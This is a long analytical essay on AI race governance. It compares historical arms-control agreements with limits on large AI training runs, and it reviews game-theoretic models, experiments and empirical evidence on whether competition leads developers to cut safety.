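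In January 1939 Szilárd, by then in New York, heard that uranium atoms could split when a neutron (a particle found in the nucleus) hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep this research secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed what happened next from letters and interviews.

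Szilárd wrote in February to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was doing similar experiments. He said that physicists might have to stop publishing and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. By mid-March both groups had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi reluctantly held back his paper, but the French had heard nothing more from Szilárd and published theirs.

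Szilárd's friends then proposed a more careful scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so nobody would lose credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a competing American team agreed, but Joliot refused.

He disliked secrecy in principle, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted everyone would keep to the pact, and if others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An inaccurate American news report had made it look as if the secret was already out. In April the team published an estimate that each split released three or four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

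In 1940, a year after a failed attempt, physicists in the United States managed to keep fission research secret. Columbia asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer. The physicist Gregory Breit began persuading American journals in June 1940, as France was falling, to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee was censoring all American fission research, without any order from the government. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

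Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. She concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for other reasons (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

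Szilárd wanted to keep results from Germany, so he never tried to reach an agreement with it. The success in keeping results secret in 1940 is a good precedent for AI companies in friendly countries that want to withhold dangerous findings, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the United States and China could agree to limits.

### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it presented the Soviet Union with a plan for international control, and Stalin agreed that the United Nations should set up a commission to study the subject. Early in 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal decided that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none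 would gain much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of a series of stages.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made the terms harsher. Violators would face punishment, possibly including atomic attack, that no member of the Security Council could veto. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States revealed nothing comparable. Private companies would keep most of the mining and refining.

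Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only afterwards would there be measures to make sure that everyone obeyed, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. The veto would remain, and each country would punish its own offenders. Each side's plan required the other to give up its main advantage first. That December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could go no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

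Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have prevented it. One cause was the order of the plan's stages. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Washington wanted them to give up both before it decided whether to continue negotiating.

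Inspection was another difficulty, because inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Several American generals did favour attacking before the Soviet Union had its own weapon. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this trade-off is an important obstacle to arms control in general, because openness that reassures a rival "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that the rival could exploit.

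Neither government wanted the deal very much either. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and thought it gave them diplomatic power. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had suggested it because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving out control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

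Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. They think success would have required much larger changes, such as the two superpowers being equal in both nuclear and conventional strength. The plan's failure is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that unfair terms ruin agreements, because fair terms would probably have failed too.

### Battleships, tests and missiles

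A generation earlier, five naval powers had accepted unequal limits on their fleets. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for every five tons of large warships that Britain and the United States could each have, Japan could have three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The five countries wanted to avoid another expensive naval race. The treaty did not provide for verification, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest this may be because everyone could watch battleships being built.

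Japan had good reason to accept a smaller fleet. The United States could afford to build far more ships, so an unlimited race might have left Japan with a fleet less than three-fifths the size of the American one. Britain and the United States also agreed not to strengthen many of their bases in the western Pacific.

Navies began competing in ships that the limits did not cover, building cruisers of about 10,000 tons, the largest that did not count as battleships. A conference in 1927 failed to limit these smaller ships, but another succeeded in 1930. Japan had come to resent its ratio, however, and in 1935 it announced that it would let the treaties expire the following year. The limits had lasted fourteen years, but they ended as the risk of war was growing.

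The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. Underground tests were harder to tell apart from earthquakes, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the treaty left these tests out. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had frightened people in both countries, but did little to slow the development of weapons.

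Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members gave up the right to build them and accepted inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other, by which point each had more to gain from keeping the bomb from other countries than from competing to spread it among allies.

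In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals. The SALT I agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against them. The treaty covered defences because a country that could stop a retaliatory strike might be tempted to attack first, and its rival would respond by building more missiles. The two countries used their own satellites to check compliance, so neither had to let inspectors in. Satellite images showed how many launchers each side had but not how many warheads each missile carried, and both sides kept adding warheads to their existing missiles.

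The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, published after the Moscow agreements, recommended studying the failure of 1946 before the next round of talks. Unlike in 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals, and neither had to give up its bombs or open its territory. But their agreement depended on there being only two of them. In 2001 the United States announced that it was leaving the ABM Treaty because of possible missiles from North Korea and Iran. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after Russian violations, and both countries had worried that it did not restrict China.

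### Germ weapons and blinding lasers

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed and then greatly expanded its programme, with tens of thousands of people developing weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, ran much of the work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

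Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured American sites in 1991. Inspections might therefore have helped by exposing the Soviet programme and by showing Soviet scientists that the American one had ended. Scharre and Lamberth still count the biological weapons ban among the most successful agreements, because most countries have kept to it. That is a fair judgement for weapons most armies don't much want, but broad compliance would offer little reassurance with a technology that could give one large cheater a decisive advantage.

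Countries banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. This ban has no inspectors either, but armies had little reason to break it because they may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind someone temporarily. The ban covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, so negotiators did not have to predict how powerful future lasers would be. Scharre and Lamberth think bans on new weapons work better when they are based on a weapon's purpose than on technical details that may change.

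Rules that permit a weapon but restrict its use have a poor record in war. Between the world wars, governments repeatedly agreed that submarines should warn merchant ships before sinking them. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shoot. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. A rule requiring soldiers to supervise AI systems closely could fail in the same way if supervision made them slower than the enemy.

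### Five conditions compared

The table compares these cases with a possible limit on the largest AI training runs. The entries are rough judgments, and "parties" means those whose cooperation was essential, not everyone who signed.

| Limit | Military value | Verification | Parties | Shared fear | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington treaty, 1922** | High | Easy | Five | Cost of a race | Unequal | Held for 14 years |
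| **Fission secrecy, 1939** | Unknown | Easy to see who published | A few laboratories | Weak | Fairly equal | Failed; American censorship worked in 1940 |
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | Very high | Hard | Two | Strong in public, weaker among leaders | Very unequal | Failed |
| **Test ban, 1963** | Limited, since testing could continue underground | Easy | Mainly two | Strong | Fairly equal | Moved tests underground |
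| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968** | Very high | Possible with inspectors | Many | Strong | Unequal | Mostly held |
| **Missile agreements, 1972** | High | Easy for launchers | Two | Strong | Fairly equal | Limited launchers, not warheads |
| **Biological weapons, 1972** | Doubtful | Very hard | Many | Moderate | Fairly equal | Soviet Union cheated |
| **Blinding lasers, 1995** | Low | Hard | Few | Moderate | Not important | Held so far |
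| **Largest AI training runs** | Possibly very high | Partly possible | Two governments, a few companies | Weak but growing | Close in models, unequal in chips | Untried |

High military value makes agreement harder but does not rule it out. Governments valued battleships and missiles greatly and still agreed to limit them, and both limits were fairly easy to verify. Equal terms help less consistently, since the Washington and non-proliferation treaties were unequal and still lasted. These cases are famous and were chosen partly for what they illustrate, so we can't infer from them how likely an AI agreement is.

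AI as a whole fails most of the tests. Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise not to use military AI to a late-nineteenth-century promise not to use industrial technology in war. Nobody could have said whether a civilian railway carrying troops broke that promise. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that AI development spans tens of companies and many countries, and recommends focusing on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to restrict the technology itself.

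A narrower limit, covering only the largest training runs, has better prospects. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor. Training the most capable models fits this description for now, and most of the companies that do it are in the United States and China. The limit therefore meets the condition on the number of parties and partly meets the condition on verification.

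AI is militarily valuable, and rivals' shared fear of it is still weak. Trump refused the slowdown that several American executives wanted in September 2026, and the AI safety channel that he and Xi agreed on that month falls well short of a limit. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from another thousand nuclear warheads, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which better AI would stop bringing an advantage.

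AI Frontiers argues that even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually. This gradual rise makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. But it also means a country that slightly exceeded the limit might gain only a little, so inspectors would not have to catch every violation.

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed on one limit when Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the laser ban, this required almost no sacrifice, since neither government was known to want what it gave up. But it is only a statement, and neither side can check whether the other is honouring it.

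### How would anyone check a limit on computing?

Counting advanced chips, the usual starting point for AI inspections, would not be enough to verify compliance with a limit on training. The same data centre could be used to answer customers' questions, which a treaty might allow, or to train a forbidden model.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell the difference:

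1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.
2. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that identifies the model without revealing it.
3. The developer keeps a record of how it trained the model, including the data and saved copies from different stages.
4. Inspectors check that the record matches the fingerprints, then repeat small parts of the training to confirm that it produces the saved copies.

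With this method, inspectors would not have to repeat the whole training run, which might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer could also prove that it had obeyed without publishing its model, which would ease the problem that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. But inspectors would still need a secure place to examine sensitive material, and both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips. Chips already in use may not be able to keep such records, so tracking would have to begin years before a treaty depended on it.

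Other researchers propose making permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Alan Hickey, who drew this idea from the 1987 missile treaty. For AI, that might mean building data centres whose chips could run AI models for customers but could not easily work together on a large training run. Owners would lose some flexibility, and engineers might get around the restriction, but inspectors would have less to examine.

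Some proposals rely less on intrusive checks. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest an "NPT+", in which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI, follow norms for its use and share the benefits with others. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have member countries regulate their own companies, share benefits, and restrict chip sales to countries that stay out. Both would give weaker countries a reason to join, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did. But Hatz notes that a club of technologically advanced states could widen the gap between countries. Critics make the same complaint about the nuclear rules.

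### Would a rival accept second place?

Countries sometimes accept a plan that locks in another's lead. Japan accepted a smaller navy under the naval treaties, and most countries agreed to have no nuclear weapons under the non-proliferation treaty, because they expected to be worse off without the agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson from the Baruch Plan that countries refuse such plans, but the Soviet Union in 1946 expected to have its own bomb before long, so it had much less reason to accept a permanent disadvantage.

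China's position in AI is closer to the Soviet one. Its best models trail American ones by months, and its leaders can reasonably expect to keep closing the gap. Beijing would probably refuse a treaty that froze each country's stock of chips at today's level, because the United States would keep its large advantage in computing. A common limit on the size of training runs would restrain the United States more, because American companies have more chips. The terms most likely to attract China are therefore the least appealing to Americans who want to preserve their lead.

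The order of the steps would matter too. If China had to declare its data centres before the United States gave up anything, it would face the choice Wallace described. The two countries could instead exchange the same information on the same day, starting with facts of little use to an attacker, and stop if either side failed to deliver.

The United States and China would each also have to trust whoever ran the inspections. A Soviet adviser predicted in 1946 that any international control body would "in reality" probably be American. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, at a time when the United States was publicly committed to winning the race. Washington could easily suspect that organisation of being under Chinese control. A body with equal numbers of American and Chinese inspectors would be slow and prone to disputes,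 but neither government would have to accept the other's word.

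## What do models of races predict about safety?

If rivals cannot agree on a limit, each has to decide alone how careful to be. Economists and game theorists have modeled that decision. In their models, developers gain speed by taking risks, and a disaster destroys some or all of what they hoped to win. Some of the models below lead to opposite conclusions because they use different assumptions, and a model can't show whether its assumptions are true of OpenAI or China.

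### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that much later work builds on. Each team has a capability, representing its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended and does not cause a disaster.

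A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while one with enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader's is higher by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. It compares two payoffs:

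1. If it overtakes, it wins with safety of about *s* − *D*, so it can expect *s* − *D*.
2. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. It is indifferent when *s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* = *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is its lead divided by enmity (*D*/*e*), or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is only 0.2. The follower gives up because its payoff would be 0.1 whether it overtook or not, and the world faces an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.2 for losing.

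This supports the safety case for a long lead, since a lead of 0.2 would double the leader's safety. But halving the enmity would have the same effect without anyone having to go faster. The high risk in the example also depends on how capability is scaled. If the best possible team has a capability of 1, a team gains as much by abandoning all its precautions as it would by going from the worst team to the best. When shortcuts give a smaller advantage than that, typical leads are larger by comparison and the race is safer.

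Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study one way to reduce enmity, in which companies promise to donate much of any enormous profit they make from AI. If the winner gives half its prize to causes that every company values at 80 per cent of winning the money itself, losing is less bad for a company. The effective enmity in the example then falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, which raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.36. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the promise could be hard to enforce, because a company that had won such a prize might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

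### When knowing more makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that information about teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster, because teams cut their precautions when they can see that a race is close. For example, suppose two teams have enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead. That lead averages one third, so the average risk rises to 67 per cent.

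With five teams, the risk is 80 per cent when no team knows any team's capability and 83 per cent when every team knows everyone's. In the two-team example, the risk is no lower when each team knows only its own capability than when each knows both, and it can be higher when enmity is low.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams had almost no idea where they stood, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now that public benchmarks show leads of a few months, though companies still keep their best models to themselves. The result is not a good argument against inspections, because an inspector can confirm that a company is respecting a limit without announcing how close its rivals are. The model also assumes that every team knows it is in a race, so it leaves out the possibility that better information will show that a feared rival isn't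 racing, as it eventually did with Germany's bomb project.

Better safety technology can also increase the risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe raised this possibility in a 2022 model of technology races between states, and a small change to the two-team race shows how it could happen. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk is 40 per cent. If researchers then made every shortcut 20 per cent less dangerous, the risk would fall to 32 per cent if the leader changed nothing. But the follower could now cut corners with less danger, and it would overtake. To stay ahead, the leader would have to cut its safety level to 0.35, which would raise the risk to 52 per cent.

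A bigger advance would still reduce the risk in this example. If researchers halved the danger of each shortcut, the risk would fall to 35 per cent, because the leader could keep its safety level at 0.3 without being overtaken, even if the follower abandoned all precautions.

### When rules help and when they harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a regulator should step in. Developers in their model copy whatever behaviour earns the most, rather than calculating their best move. A careless developer works *v* times as fast as a careful one, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. If the final prize is close and much larger than any income along the way, two thresholds matter.

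If everyone is careless, they all reach the prize *v* times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − *p*. They would earn more by all being careful if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*.

Careful behaviour spreads by itself only at a higher level of risk. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, a careless developer therefore wins three times as much as a careful one on average, and does so *v* times as fast. Being careful is the better strategy only if the risk *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*).

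If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the model's thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, rules reduce developers' earnings by more than the setbacks they prevent would have. Between the thresholds, rules help because all developers would be better off if they were careful, but competition makes them careless. Above 78 per cent, developers are careful even without rules.

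That last result offers little reassurance, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. They get the same thresholds when participants in the race share the setbacks, but a disaster that mostly hurt people outside the race would be a reason for rules at much lower levels of risk.

The advice for regulators also depends on how long the race lasts. If the prize is very distant, income earned along the way matters more, and developers can become too cautious when the risk is low, so a regulator would do better to encourage risk-taking. Two regulators who agreed about the danger could therefore reasonably disagree about the rules if one expected AGI in three years and the other in thirty.

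These calculations treat every developer as competing equally with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, 2020) instead put developers in networks where a few have many connections and most have few. Careless behaviour became much less common, and there was less need for rules. They suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few well-connected companies. This seems plausible for frontier AI, which has only a few leading companies, but the effect depends on developers copying successful neighbours.

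### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three American laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. The laboratory that arrives first has the best chance of a commercial prize.

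| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three laboratories racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Common rule, no limit on delay** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Two laboratories racing** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Four laboratories racing** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

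The difference comes from what each laboratory takes into account. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a laboratory will accept it. Under a common rule, the only drawback of waiting is that profits arrive later, so a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the other two laboratories bear the rest, and this triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. The fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

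Gan calculated the 69 months but assumed the 18 months. He took that assumption, the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe and the number of companies from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the commercial competition so that they would choose that share.

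The results depend heavily on some of these inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule cuts it to 4 per cent, so there is less to gain. If the probability is below about 12 per cent, Gan's method stops working, because laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even with no prize to win. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates for AI catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent, though those estimates are not for a full-speed race.

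The common rule would also nearly stop capability research, leaving it only 0.06 per cent of computing power. A government that tolerated only a year's delay would get less than half of the reduction in risk. Gan's calculation also leaves out foreign competitors. Chinese models are only months behind, so 69 months would give Chinese companies ample time to overtake unless they were under the same rule.

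Gan concludes that the White House Accord, with its promised audits, will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions that each company remains free to choose its speed and that audits can affect only its safety work. Those assumptions are reasonable because the Accord sets no limits on speed and no penalties, but the model doesn't include the possibility that an auditor's findings could delay a release.

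Audits could still reduce the danger. If they led every laboratory to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though laboratories would respond to the extra safety by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. Laboratories also go faster if safety research becomes more productive. In Gan's calculations, the faster race then cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit, a milder side effect than in the two-team example.

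Gan also found that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because knowing that a rival is close behind is different from sharing its discoveries. In the two-team race, a follower can still get ahead by cutting corners, but if all findings are published immediately, nobody can get ahead and so nobody gains by hurrying. Real companies publish late and keep a lot private, and publication would also help foreign rivals.

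### Can self-interest favour a pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that pausing work on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest, whereas governments often assume that a country would be foolish to slow down when a rival might not. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but readers can check the algebra behind the argument for themselves.

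Two states each choose either to race or to "pause", which means developing slowly enough to be completely safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose *C* if there is a catastrophe. In the harshest version of the model, the state that doesn't win gets 0 if there is no catastrophe.

If the two states are level and both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. On the model's standard settings, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent but also risks catastrophe. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6, so above that value neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

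If the other state is certain to race, pausing is the better choice only when *C* is above about 8.9, meaning that catastrophe is about nine times as bad as victory is good, or worse. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the two states are in a stag hunt, where each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. Below 1.6 they race. If one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

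The disagreement is therefore partly about values. Someone who considers living under a rival's domination nearly as bad as extinction will choose a low *C* and will race. Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of the danger are rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. But a government can be concerned about a danger without considering it worse than defeat, and Trump's refusal of a slowdown in September 2026 suggests that his government does not consider it worse.

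*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous shared disaster will not deter anyone. In a simplified version of the argument, AGI causes a catastrophe with probability *q* whoever deploys it, and everyone then loses *C*. A state that deploys first expects (1 − *q*) times the prize, minus *qC*. A state that waits gets no prize and still expects to lose *qC*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so each state deploys however large *C* is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational states deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

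The two models differ on whether one side's restraint makes the world safer. Roussel and colleagues assume it does, because a careful winner causes no catastrophe. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will deploy anyway, so holding back provides no protection. Katja Grace's comparison with a crowd on thin ice fits the first assumption. If she is right, the payoffs differ from those of an ordinary arms race because running faster can harm the runner even before anyone else reacts.

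Roussel and colleagues' assumption seems closer to the truth for most of a race, since careful developers presumably cause fewer disasters than careless ones. Gan's calculations are consistent with this. If one of three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule achieves. Tan's assumption becomes more realistic at the very end of a race, when a government believes its rival will deploy within weeks whatever happens. Even then, Tan thinks liability for unsafe deployment or an agreement to share the prize could remove the reason to rush.

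Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whose payoff tables are discussed above, also argue that racing can provoke a rival, and that a country that holds back can use the time to negotiate or threaten penalties. This is hard to represent in a payoff table, where each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. The two take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no state is in that situation.

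They doubt that a state could achieve lasting dominance, partly because it might need to be fifteen steps ahead rather than one. If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, a large lead would be easier to get, but people would also be more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no state would have won. They accept that a decisive lead is still possible, but supporters of racing who count rapid self-improvement as a benefit must also count the greater risk of losing control.

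### Race games with people and language models

Experiments can test how people behave when they face the incentives in a model. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited players online, paired them as competing companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and could then end at any time. The player in front won 100 points but might lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

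In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 when it was 60 per cent and 7 when it was 90 per cent. Sensible players should therefore have been much more careful at the higher risks. But players often chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90 per cent, and the researchers found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, although they had predicted one before the experiment. The researchers had also predicted that players' attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand, would affect their choices, but they found no sign of this.

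The finding in the paper's title came from a post hoc analysis. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so, and this result held in every version of the analysis. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions, and barely so. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further ahead tended to choose it more often.

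Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful. Testing that would require a comparison group that played alone for the same rewards. The losses also fell only on the players who took the risks, whereas the worst AI accidents would harm people who had no part in the decision. The experiment does suggest that people become less careful when their rivals are careless, which is a reason for companies to let rivals see their precautions.

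In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players, who chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 per cent. The humans also varied much more in how they played. Their games included all eleven of the common patterns the researchers found, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

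It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 per cent of the time. When Pham and colleagues told models to act as a very cautious executive or a very bold one, the share of Unsafe choices changed by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a government used language models to rehearse an AI race, the results would mostly reflect how it had described the players.

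## Does competition make companies cut safety?

In most models of AI races, rivals take more risks than a developer working alone, but whether real companies do so has to be measured. This is difficult in AI because only a few companies build frontier models, they all compete with one another, and nobody can observe what they would have done without rivals. Economists have better evidence from industries in which thousands of firms or laboratories face different amounts of competition.

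### Protein structures and exhaust tests

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and whoever publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. They used only facts known before each structure was solved, such as how many papers had already discussed the protein, to predict how many citations it would attract. They then compared promising structures (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (the 10th).

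The promising structures were about 60 per cent more likely than the others to be the subject of a race between teams, although fewer than one in ten were. Teams finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality was also lower on promising projects when the same scientist led both promising and less promising ones, so careless scientists choosing exciting topics don't fully explain the difference.

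Important proteins might simply be harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size reduced the estimate by only a tenth. A comparison group provided a better check. About a fifth of the structures came from publicly funded structural genomics groups, which were trying to map as many proteins as possible and published only 19 per cent of their structures in journals, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists. The two groups did about equally good work on unpromising proteins, but the scientists competing for credit did worse on promising ones, which suggests that competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition researchers expected. Those who expected more worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

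Other scientists eventually repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimated that this had cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per repeat. AI companies can also often fix a rushed model by releasing an update, but an update would not help if the first serious failure were a catastrophe.

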